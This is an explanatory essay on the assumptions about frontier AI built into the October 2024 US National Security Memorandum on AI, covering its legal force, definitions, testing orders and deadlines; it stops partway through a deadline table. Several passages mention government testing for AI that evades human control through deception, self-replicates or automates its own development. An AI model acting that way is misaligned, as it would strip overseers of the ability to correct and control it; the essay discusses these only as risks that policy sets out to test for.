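# What the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI Assumed About Frontier AI

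## The memorandum and the question of what it assumed

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). In it he instructed government agencies on how to support the American companies that build AI, use AI in defence and intelligence work, and deal with other countries over rules for it. The White House published a companion document the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, with rules on the uses of AI that agencies had to avoid or control.

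Officials presented NSM-25 as the first US national security memorandum on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier of AI would have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near future".

That premise can be read in many ways. The near future could mean two years or ten. An advance could be a better tool for translating intercepted phone calls or a machine that does the work of an entire intelligence agency. Any policy on a technology rests on capability assumptions, which are beliefs, written down or not, about what the technology can do or soon will. The question about NSM-25 is which capability assumptions Biden's officials built into it, and above all whether they thought AI powerful enough to remake society was only a few years off.

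### What a national security memorandum is

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the parts of the executive branch that deal with defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Presidents have issued such orders since the early Cold War, and each tends to rename them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), they were called National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama, and National Security Presidential Memoranda in Donald Trump's first term. Biden chose the name "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for “Highest Standards of Transparency”* recorded at the time.

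A presidential directive's name does not affect its legal force. In January 2000 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether a directive was weaker than an executive order, the better-known form. Randolph Moss replied in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that the two have the same effect, because their force depends on the substance of the president's decision and not on the document's title. He cited a 1945 opinion that had treated a letter from Franklin Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. He also concluded that, unless its text provides otherwise, a directive stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a president acts on it again.

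That second point mattered for NSM-25 because Biden signed it twelve days before an election in which he was not a candidate. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston pointed out that a new president would be in office when many of its deadlines fell, whoever won. By the end of January 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order that called for NSM-25 and, in a new order (Federal Register, 2025), had told officials to review everything done under the old one. NSM-25 itself remained in place until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

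The orders in NSM-25 bound only the executive branch. Biden addressed them to twenty-six officials, from the Vice President and the Secretary of State to the directors of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Under section 8, no private party gains a right it could enforce in court, and every order depends on Congress having provided the money. The memorandum placed no duties on AI companies, so a developer could decline if the government asked for access to a model before release. A reporter raised the weakness of voluntary commitments on a White House press call the day before publication. A senior official answered that the memorandum emphasized commitments the government was making about its own use of AI.

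### Origin, structure and the classified annex

The idea for NSM-25 came from Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI of 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 directed the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to lead an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum to the president within 270 days, by 26 July 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). Biden signed the memorandum about three months after that deadline.

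Section 4.8 also set much of the memorandum's content. The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, military and related work, which fall under separate rules from civilian ones. It had to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with specific practices for managing risk where a use might affect people's rights or safety. It also had to order action against adversaries who might use AI to threaten the United States or its allies. The section did not require a forecast of how far AI would advance, so if NSM-25 lacks one, its absence may mean only that none was required.

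The finished text has eight sections. The first gives the reasons for the policy, including a passage on where AI was heading, and the second sets three objectives:

1. The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government should use powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security.
3. The United States should shape a stable and responsible system of international AI governance.

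Sections 3 to 5 turn these objectives into orders. Under the first, Biden told agencies to help AI specialists get to the United States quickly, make it easier to build data centres and power lines, and protect American AI from foreign spies. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main government contact for companies willing to have their models tested. An official on the White House call described NSM-25 as the institute's "formal charter". Under the second objective, he ordered changes to hiring, purchasing and the rules on agencies' own use of AI. Under the third, he gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms, with guidance on how to engage competitors.

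Most of these orders appear in a list under the words "Consistent with these goals", after a paragraph that sets out the policy and the reason for it. Each order, or tasking, requires a named agency to do a stated thing, often within a set number of days. What the drafters wrote about AI and what they told agencies to do about it are therefore two kinds of evidence about their assumptions, and the two may suggest different assumptions. For example, the drafters could describe AI in grand terms, as they did in section 1 with "era-defining technology", and then order something as modest as a working group on procurement.

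The last three sections cover reporting, definitions and legal provisos. The main departments must report to the president each year, for at least five years, on what they have done.

Biden did not publish all of NSM-25. Section 1 mentions a classified annex on further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and the annual reports had to cover the annex's taskings too. On the press call, an official said that most of the memorandum was public and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Such secrecy is ordinary, and according to the Congressional Research Service, many national security directives stay classified for years or decades after the administration that issued them has left office. The annex might estimate much more precisely than the public text when, for example, a rival state's models could run a cyberattack without human help. Nobody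 without access can check, so any finding about what NSM-25 assumed applies only to its public text.

### Frontier AI, AGI and transformative AI

Three terms come up again and again in arguments about how fast AI is moving. Only the first appears in NSM-25.

Section 7 defines a *frontier AI model* as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) or similar assessments. In the CSIS explainer, Allen and Goldston give the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. They contrast these with the single-purpose systems, such as face recognition, that had occupied defence planners for most of the previous decade. In their reading, NSM-25 mostly leaves out those older systems, while the Framework covers all kinds of AI. Officials on the White House call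 used the phrase in much the same way, for what had come out of "the transformer and large language model revolution". A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the transformer is the neural network design such models use.

"Frontier" is a relative word. The best model of any year is at the frontier, however capable it is, so a policy on frontier AI does not by itself imply a view of how capable AI will become.

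*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Definitions differ mainly in how many tasks it must do and how well. An example would be a single system that could prepare a tax appeal, find the fault in a satellite's software, and plan and write up a study of a disease outbreak, each as well as a competent professional, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks.

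*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which over several generations moved most people in the countries it reached from farms to towns and factories. AI taking over most office work within twenty years would be a change of that size. Transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. An AGI that was very expensive to run might change little for a long time. Narrower systems that excelled at designing drugs, materials and machines might transform society even if none of them was an AGI.

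The last two terms do not appear in the public text, but this does not settle what the memorandum assumed. Government drafters habitually avoid contested terms, and they could have described the concept without naming it.

### Three readings and how to test them

NSM-25 could rest on any of three attitudes to the future of AI.

- **Reading (a): continued progress.** The drafters expected the recent run of improvement to go on. They had watched language models get better year after year and planned for more of it, without committing themselves to where it would end.
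- **Reading (b): transformative AI soon.** The drafters expected AI on the scale of the industrial revolution within about five years of signature, which means by late 2029.
- **Reading (c): no forecast.** The drafters thought the course of AI too uncertain to call, and wrote orders meant to be useful in several futures, including one in which progress stalls.

Reading (b) is by far the most demanding, because it includes (a) and adds a level of capability and a date. Five years is a rough cut-off, though it happens to match the minimum period of annual reporting. Readings (a) and (c) are closer together, and a text can lean towards both, because someone may think further progress is most likely and still want orders that would hold up without it.

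Because (b) is such a strong claim, it needs specific support in the text of NSM-25: a date by which the drafters expected AI of that order, a description of such AI, or a tasking that makes sense only if it arrives soon. The description might be of systems that could do most of the work of human researchers, or that could double an economy's growth rate. A description alone would be weaker support than a date, since it would show that the drafters had the possibility in mind but not that they thought it was close. If NSM-25 contains none of the three, individual officials may still have privately believed (b), but the evidence for that is what they said at the time and afterwards, not the text of the memorandum.

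The part of the test about taskings is the easiest to get wrong, because preparing for something looks like expecting it. Suppose a river town's engineers put the chance of a serious flood at 1 in 100 in any year, and the damage at $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million a year. The council can map the flood plain, mark evacuation routes, store sandbags and forbid new houses on the lowest ground. If this plan costs $500,000 a year and would halve the damage, it saves an average of $1.5 million a year. It is therefore worth having even though the council expects no serious flood next year.

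Now suppose the same council moves every patient out of the riverside hospital one night. That is expensive and dangerous, and pointless unless the river is about to flood, so this action does show that the council expects a flood.

We can sort taskings by how many resources they would take and whether they would still be sensible if transformative AI were thirty years off or never came. An order to test new models for their ability to help with a cyberattack takes few resources and is useful whether transformative AI comes soon, in decades or never. An order to prepare by 2027 for running an intelligence agency after machines had taken over most of its analysts' work would be far more disruptive, and would make sense only if transformative AI were close.

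If the drafters ordered agencies to test for a capability, even as a precaution, they must have thought it likely enough to justify the effort. So even reading (c) credits them with assuming that AI might soon do things the government would need to discover early.

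## What the policy section says about the pace and direction of AI

Section 1 of NSM-25 gives the reasons for the orders that follow, so a reader would expect to find any forecast about AI there. Only one paragraph, 1(e), deals directly with where AI was going. The others cover what had already happened to the technology, why it matters for national security, and what the government risks by using it too slowly.

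### The era and the paradigm

The National Security Memorandum on AI says in section 1(b) that American security institutions came through earlier technological transitions by developing submarines, aircraft, space systems and cyber tools, and by pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. In section 1(c), it calls AI "an era-defining technology".

The examples in 1(b) set a lower bar for "era-defining" than transformative AI, though someone who expected transformative AI could also have used the phrase. Radar changed how air forces found their targets, and nuclear propulsion let submarines stay under water for months, but neither moved most of the population into new kinds of work. By that standard, AI would be era-defining if it mattered to armies and spy agencies as much as radar did. The memorandum also says AI "has emerged", which implies that the era had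 already begun by October 2024, with the models of that year.

Less than three months after NSM-25, Biden signed an executive order that used a similar expression. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), begins by calling AI "a defining technology of our era". The phrase looks more like the administration's standard way of saying that AI was important than a measured judgment of how far the technology would advance.

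In section 1(d), the drafters described "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that had taken place mostly outside government. AI developers had moved from single-purpose systems to large models that they train once on broad data and adapt to many jobs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford paper that coined the term "foundation model", also called this change a "paradigm shift". The shift was at least three years old by the time of NSM-25, and the drafters reported it as something that had already happened and did not predict another.

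The most urgent language in section 1 is about the government's slowness. Officials "must urgently consider" how the current paradigm "could transform the national security mission", and if they fail to act "with responsible speed" the country risks losing ground to its competitors. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented on the memorandum line by line in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). One of them, Michael Depp, noted that the government had funded or guided most of the older technologies in 1(b), but clearly not AI. His colleague Paul Scharre argued that if American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead was not much of an advantage. On those figures, the government had good reason to hurry even if models stopped improving, so the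 drafters could have been in a hurry without expecting a leap in AI.

### The argument of section 1(e)

Section 1(e) is short enough to set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict technological change with certainty.
2. Four "foundational drivers" have underpinned recent progress in AI: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data.
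3. These drivers "show little sign of abating".
4. So AI under the current paradigm "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Each driver raises capability by letting a developer do more training or do it better.

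An algorithmic improvement is a change in method, such as a better network design, that achieves the same performance with less computation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The memorandum's word "compounding" fits this well, since two halvings leave a quarter of the original computation and three leave an eighth.

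More efficient hardware gives developers more calculations per dollar, and more investment gives them more dollars to spend on the largest training runs. The same paper estimates that the computation used in these runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while the cost of training frontier systems grew about 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2024. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that computation per dollar grew only about 1.7 times a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. This split is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

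A large model trained on too few examples tends to memorise them. Training sets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Some of these gains multiply. If a developer has four times the computation after a year, and a year of better algorithms makes each unit of it go 2.8 times as far, the combined effect is about the same as having eleven times the computation with the old methods. The drafters' list leaves out one other way to improve performance, which is to let a finished model use more computation on each question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also covers this method and gives evidence that it often brings smooth gains on reasoning problems.

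The first premise is true but adds little to the argument, because a planner needs odds rather than certainty. Its main use is to warn readers not to treat what follows as a prediction. A great deal of evidence supports the second premise. The DeepMind researchers make nearly the same claim about computation, data and algorithms, and consider it strongly supported.

The third premise was a fair observation in October 2024. The DeepMind researchers rely on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, which they call the most detailed on the subject. It concluded that training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030 despite limits on electricity, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes. But the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about the year after next, and investment is especially vulnerable. Frontier training runs already cost about $500 million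 in computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the models do not earn enough, companies may cut back sharply. On the rough split above, computation would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of four. Over five years, it would increase ten to fifteen times instead of a thousandfold.

The drivers also depend on each other, which the memorandum's list does not show. Companies invest because each new model is better than the last, and that improvement comes partly from earlier investment. A single disappointing generation of models could therefore weaken both investment and the growth in computation.

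The biggest gap in the argument is between the third premise and the conclusion. Even if developers keep adding computation, data and research, the conclusion follows only if these additions keep producing more capability, and the drafters of NSM-25 never stated that premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists it as a separate claim. The DeepMind researchers find only "reasonable support" for it, add that the opposite outcome is "certainly possible", and trust it least of the three.

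Their case for it rests largely on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and the size of its prediction errors. The relationship is smooth over a huge range, but the returns diminish. As an invented example, if every tenfold increase in computation cut a model's error by a tenth, a developer who started with an error of 100 and a budget of $10 million would reach 90 for $100 million, 81 for $1 billion and about 73 for $10 billion. The growth of the drivers matters so much because even steady improvement requires inputs to keep multiplying.

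A developer also learns little from a lower error about which skills a model will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved suddenly once users prompted them to work step by step. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the four drivers could not have told the Pentagon what year a model would be able to plan a cyberattack.

With the missing premise added, 1(e) is a reasonable extrapolation, provided that current methods remain dominant. The memorandum seems to account for that condition. It limits the conclusion to AI "under the current paradigm", mentions "previous paradigms of AI" in the next sentence, and says in section 7 that "future paradigms" might make different technical secrets worth protecting. The conclusion hardly needs the extra premise anyway, because it is only that AI *may* keep improving, which is true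 as long as nothing rules it out.

Paragraph 1(e) gives no rate, date or end point. The drafters could have supplied at least a rate and a date for the inputs. Commenting on the paragraph, Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that the trends could probably continue until developers trained frontier models with at least 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by 2030. At fourfold growth a year, that takes a little over six and a half years. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published three months after NSM-25, gives the same multiple for 2030, measured from the largest models of 2023. But a rate for the inputs would not have given a rate for capability, and the same report describes disagreement among experts about what AI would be able to do even in the coming months.

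The range of possible end points is just as wide. For the 2026 edition of that report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development drew up four scenarios for 2030 and considered them all plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems still need people to check their work. If it slows, they become useful assistants. If rapid progress continues, they become expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people across cognitive work. The last three scenarios easily fit the conclusion of 1(e). The first technically fits too, because a stall would not show that continued progress had been impossible in 2024.

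### How strong the verbs are

Intelligence officers have long worried about words like "may". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate in which he and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He went on to propose a scale on which "likely" meant a chance of about 75 per cent, give or take 12. "May", "might" and "could" would mean only that something was possible. He thought writers should use them when a matter was important but the evidence did not justify any odds, to alert the reader that contingency planning might be necessary.

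*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives American intelligence agencies an official scale for expressing probability. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 per cent. These standards cover intelligence analysis, so they did not apply to NSM-25, a presidential memorandum. But Biden addressed the memorandum to the heads of several intelligence agencies, whose staff routinely interpret such words, and the two scales are useful for assessing its claims.

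| Wording in section 1 | Time | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI "has emerged as an era-defining technology" (1(c)) | Present | Stated as fact |
| The drivers "show little sign of abating" (1(e)) | Present | Stated as fact |
| "The AI frontier is moving quickly" (1(h)) | Present | Stated as fact |
| AI "is likely to affect almost all domains" of national security (1(g)) | Future | Probable |
| The current paradigm "could transform the national security mission" (1(d)) | Future | Possible, no odds |
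| AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" (1(e)) | Future | Possible, no odds |

The memorandum's policy section makes confident claims about AI's present but is cautious about its future. The only thing it says will probably happen concerns how many areas AI will affect, and AI could affect almost all of them without improving much, as email did. The section doesn't estimate how likely AI is to reach any given level of power, which is the point that matters for transformative AI.

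The memorandum's use of "may" is easy to overread, since officials write the word out of habit and a text that has to satisfy many agencies tends to end up with the weaker verb. But the memorandum is firmer in section 3.2, which says foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI innovations. That is close to the strongest term on either scale. The word "soon" appears only once in the public text, and it describes rivals' spending rather than what AI will be able to do. Section 3.1 warns that competitors "may soon devote resources" to AI research that American developers could not match without government support.

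The plainest remark about pace in section 1 is "The AI frontier is moving quickly". The memorandum doesn't specify how quickly, and it tells officials to "stay attuned to ongoing technical developments". Later passages are similar. Section 4.2 cites the "rapid rate of ongoing technological change" as a reason to write rules that can adapt, and section 6 cites the speed of AI's evolution as a reason for agencies to learn quickly. These passages suggest that the drafters were sure AI was changing fast but unsure how far the change would go. That fits reading (c), in which they had no forecast, at least as well as reading (a), in which they expected progress to continue.

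Biden had used similar language a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its opening statement of purpose says that "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compels the United States to lead, and one of its principles is to protect privacy "as AI continues advancing". The order's wording is, if anything, more confident than NSM-25's, since it assumes that AI will keep advancing where NSM-25 uses "may". But the order's opening sections don't explain why AI was improving. NSM-25 added an explanation, which Scharre welcomed as an important acknowledgment of the trend towards larger and more general models.

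### The missing terms, and the test for a date or a description

The White House text of the memorandum does not contain "AGI", "general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The nearest expressions are "general-purpose", which occurs several times, "generality", and "general reasoning", one of the abilities that the AI Safety Institute was to find ways to measure. The memorandum uses "transform" for the national security mission and "transformation" for changes inside the government.

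This absence shows that the policy did not depend on AGI. An official who thought AGI was a fantasy could have carried out every order in NSM-25 without changing their mind. The memorandum also did not commit the government to a definition of AGI or a view of when it might arrive.

The absence of the term "AGI" does not show that the drafters thought AGI was far away. Even someone who privately expected it by 2027 might have left out such a contested term, if only because it might have dominated press coverage.

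For that reason a description matters more than the term, and the best candidate is in 1(g), which suggests that many functions then served by "individual bespoke tools" might be better fulfilled by systems that draw on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". For example, an intelligence agency that has one program to translate intercepted messages and another to sort satellite images could run both jobs on a single model. That would be a real change in how the agency buys and runs its software, but the model would replace the two programs, not the analysts who use them. Section 1 describes nothing like the fastest of the four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems work on their own towards broad strategic goals and revise those goals when circumstances change.

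The phrase "more powerful and general-purpose" in section 1 describes a direction of progress that includes AGI, which is the best support there for reading (b), transformative AI within about five years. But progress in that direction need not reach AGI. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes five assumptions, and the continued success of current methods is only one of them. The paper separately assumes that AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people, and that AI could speed up its own development by automating research. Even with both, it treats the timing as uncertain. Section 1 of NSM-25 makes neither of these two assumptions.

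The drafters also gave no year by which they expected AI of any particular ability. The White House fact sheet's phrase "in the near future" doesn't specify one, and the closest match in the memorandum is "near-future AI systems", which the drafters used for models that agencies would have to test. As worded, section 1 fails the first two parts of the test for reading (b) because it doesn't date or describe transformative AI.

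## What the definitions, tests and deadlines presuppose

An order has to specify details that a statement of policy can leave vague, such as which AI models it covers, what testers should look for and how long agencies have to comply. The details in NSM-25 can be better evidence of its assumptions about AI than the language of section 1, because agencies had to act on them.

### A definition that moves with the frontier

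Section 7 of the memorandum defines a frontier AI model as one "near the cutting-edge of performance", so a tester has to compare it with other models from the same time.

On 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart compared it with the previous version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. It outperformed all three at software engineering and general reasoning, but solved slightly fewer of 40 public hacking challenges than the best of them (32.5 per cent against 35 per cent). These results put it near the cutting edge, so it was a frontier AI model when Biden signed the memorandum.

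Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also fits the definition. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, ranks it first of 74 models, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. It has little else in common with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days by coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate agents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. By then Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer fit the definition, although it had not changed, because other models had overtaken it.

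The definition assumes almost nothing about the future, except that someone can rank the models. The drafters expected testers to do this mainly with "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks". But once every leading model answers nearly all of a benchmark's questions, the scores no longer separate them, and if the questions are public, developers may train on them, accidentally or deliberately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists several well-known tests as "legacy evaluations", including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its index in October 2026, 60 per cent of the index rested on private test sets or held-out answers. The definition can still be applied only because the drafters added "or similar assessments".

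The definition also leaves "near" undefined. At the launch of that index, the leading model scored 58, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The definition gives no way to decide which of the last two was near the frontier. This would be a serious fault in a law with penalties, but it mattered much less in NSM-25 because companies chose whether to have their models tested.

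### The fixed threshold in the 2023 order

Biden had used a different method a year earlier. In Executive Order 14110, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

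Apparently, no model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed that order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. A reporting duty that applies to no existing model makes sense only if its drafters expect bigger ones. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, it would double in six months and cross the threshold in the middle of 2024. By the end of 2028 it would reach about 5 × 10^28, or 500 times the threshold.

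Kumar and Manning also estimated how many models different kinds of rule would cover. They projected the total computation used for AI and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the way developers had done from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the forecast period.

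These forecasts are rough because Kumar and Manning combined two very different growth estimates using weights they call subjective, and their database leaves out many smaller models. But the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. As long as computation keeps growing, a fixed threshold catches more models every year, while a relative one rises with the frontier. NSM-25 ranks models by performance rather than computation, but it should also keep the number of models manageable for a small testing body, which can keep up with a dozen or so a year more easily than a hundred.

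A moving definition also has a drawback. A model that could help an amateur make a chemical weapon may stop being a frontier model when a better one comes out, even though it is no safer. NSM-25 dealt with this by borrowing the term "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 order, which depends on what a model can do. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. If any agency found that such a model could significantly harm the public, NSM-25 required the AI Safety Institute to be the government's contact with the developer, whether or not the model was at the frontier.

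President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. NSM-25 stayed in force with definitions that still pointed to the revoked order, a problem the drafters may not have foreseen.

### Critical technical artifacts

Section 7 also introduces "critical technical artifacts", meaning information, usually specific to one model or a group of related ones, that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use the model's capabilities. The memorandum gives a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, as the main example, and says that training data and code sometimes count as well. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but the resulting weights are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it can use the model for the price of the computers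 needed to run it.

The term matters in section 3.2, on foreign spying. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to such artifacts or to other secrets about building powerful AI. This order does not depend on a forecast, because the weights of the best models were already worth stealing in 2024.

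The memorandum's definition of critical technical artifacts (CTAs) ends with the sentence "Future paradigms may rely on different CTAs." If developers learned to build systems that keep learning after release, the most valuable thing to steal might be the record of what a system had learned from its customers, and the weights from the day of release might be worth little. The order would still apply, because the memorandum defines CTAs by the money they would save a thief.

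This is the clearest sign in the operative parts that the drafters had considered a future in which today's large models are no longer the leading kind of AI. It doesn't show whether they expected the replacement to be more powerful or only cheaper, or when they thought it might come. Someone sure that existing methods would produce transformative AI by 2029 would have had less reason to add the sentence. But lawyers add such provisos to all sorts of documents, so it is only slight evidence for reading (c), that the drafters had no forecast.

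### The tests of current and near-future systems

Most of what NSM-25 assumes about dangerous capabilities is in section 3.3, where Biden ordered agencies to test "current and near-future AI systems". NSM-25 does not specify how far the near future extends. In his 2023 order, Biden had similarly told the Energy Department to build tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. Both phrases suggest that the government was preparing for the next model or two.

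Biden divided the testing of AI models by subject and by whether it was classified. The AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified testing for everything except nuclear risk. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyberattack risks, and the Energy Department would handle testing related to nuclear and radiological weapons. Within 180 days, the institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, checking for four abilities in particular.

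- **Helping with cyberattacks.** The National Security Agency also had 120 days to develop a capability for classified tests of how far AI could speed up offensive operations.
- **Speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons.** Several agencies had 210 days to draw up a plan for classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for a weapons programme. The Energy Department then had until day 270 to set up a pilot project with the facilities to run them.
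- **Carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously.** This would cover a system that chose a target, broke in and covered its tracks without a person directing each step.
- **Automating the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.** No other agency had a matching order.

The Energy Department's nuclear programme was the most detailed. It had to include automated tests, an interface for people to probe a model, and a secure way to move companies' models into government facilities. Once a model arrived, the department had 30 days to finish a first evaluation. It had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller set of examples). A model that contains little information about warhead design might contain much more after fine-tuning on the right documents.

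Language models already had some of the abilities on the institute's list. NIST reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the British institute's hacking challenges at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level of difficulty. The model scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions about biological research, but it sometimes did better than the experts when the American testers gave it access to specialist software. In October 2024, a tester who had seen these results could have wanted to test the next model without believing in AGI.

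The testing orders do, however, presuppose that there would be a next model worth testing. The memorandum called for an "enduring capability" at the Commerce Department, "rapid systematic" tests at the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, and "regular updating" of the nuclear tests. If no later model had surpassed the best of 2024, one thorough round of testing would have covered most of the danger, with a few more rounds as other developers caught up. A permanent programme is worth much more if each generation of models can do things that the last one could not. The testing orders therefore support reading (a), continued progress, more strongly than the sentence in section 1 that AI "may continue" to become more powerful.

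### Testing whether AI can build AI

The order to test for automated AI development is the strongest sign in the public text that the drafters took far-reaching capabilities seriously. It could refer to something as modest as a criminal asking a model to retrain a freely available one for hacking and release it on the internet. But the words also cover AI that does AI research. If one system could build a better successor, and the successor could do the same, progress might become much faster than the trends in section 1 suggest. Most arguments that transformative AI could come suddenly depend on some version of this idea.

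Testing for a capability does not imply expecting it, though. In his 2023 order, for example, Biden listed evasion of human control among the dangers of dual-use models and required companies to report the results of any tests for "self-replication". Yet NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative risk" in a report.

The institute had also started this work before Biden ordered it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to their models before and after release (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared their results with Anthropic before the model's release, and those tests already had a part on "software and AI development". A later joint test of OpenAI's o1 did too, according to NIST. The drafters were at least partly writing down what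 the institute already did.

In that part of the Sonnet tests, the American testers gave the model ordinary programming tools and asked it to improve the quality or speed of existing machine-learning models. They scored the results from 0 per cent, for no improvement, to 100 per cent, for the most improvement that humans had achieved. The model averaged 57 per cent, against 48 per cent for the best comparison model. Tuning an existing model on a set task is a small part of an AI researcher's job, which also includes deciding what to build, assembling the data and noticing that an expensive training run has gone wrong, so the score doesn't mean that the model could do 57 per cent of that job. The testers said they ran the exercise to find out whether AI could help engineers to improve other software.

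The order was, however, more than a formality. The drafters chose only four abilities from the many they could have named, so somebody involved must have thought that near-future models might make real progress towards automating AI development. That belief is considerably weaker than expecting models to automate it within five years.

The planned response to a worrying result is better evidence of how likely the drafters thought one was. The institute would share its findings with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer, suggest ways to reduce the risk, and summarise its assessments in a yearly report to the president. This procedure was the same for a model that could write convincing malware and one that could replace the staff of an AI laboratory. If officials had thought a model was likely to pass the automation test soon, they would have wanted a separate plan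 for that.

### The deadlines

The public text contains thirty tasks with deadlines counted from the day of signature. The table lists the calendar dates and the main work due on each.

| Days | Date | Taskings | Main work due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | 1 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | 3 | Meeting on faster visas; review of intelligence priorities; committee on AI talent |
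| 120 | 21 February 2025 | 4 | Classified cyber testing; nuclear testing; staff training; strategy on international norms |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | 2 | Study of joint AI development with allies; minimum cybersecurity guidance |
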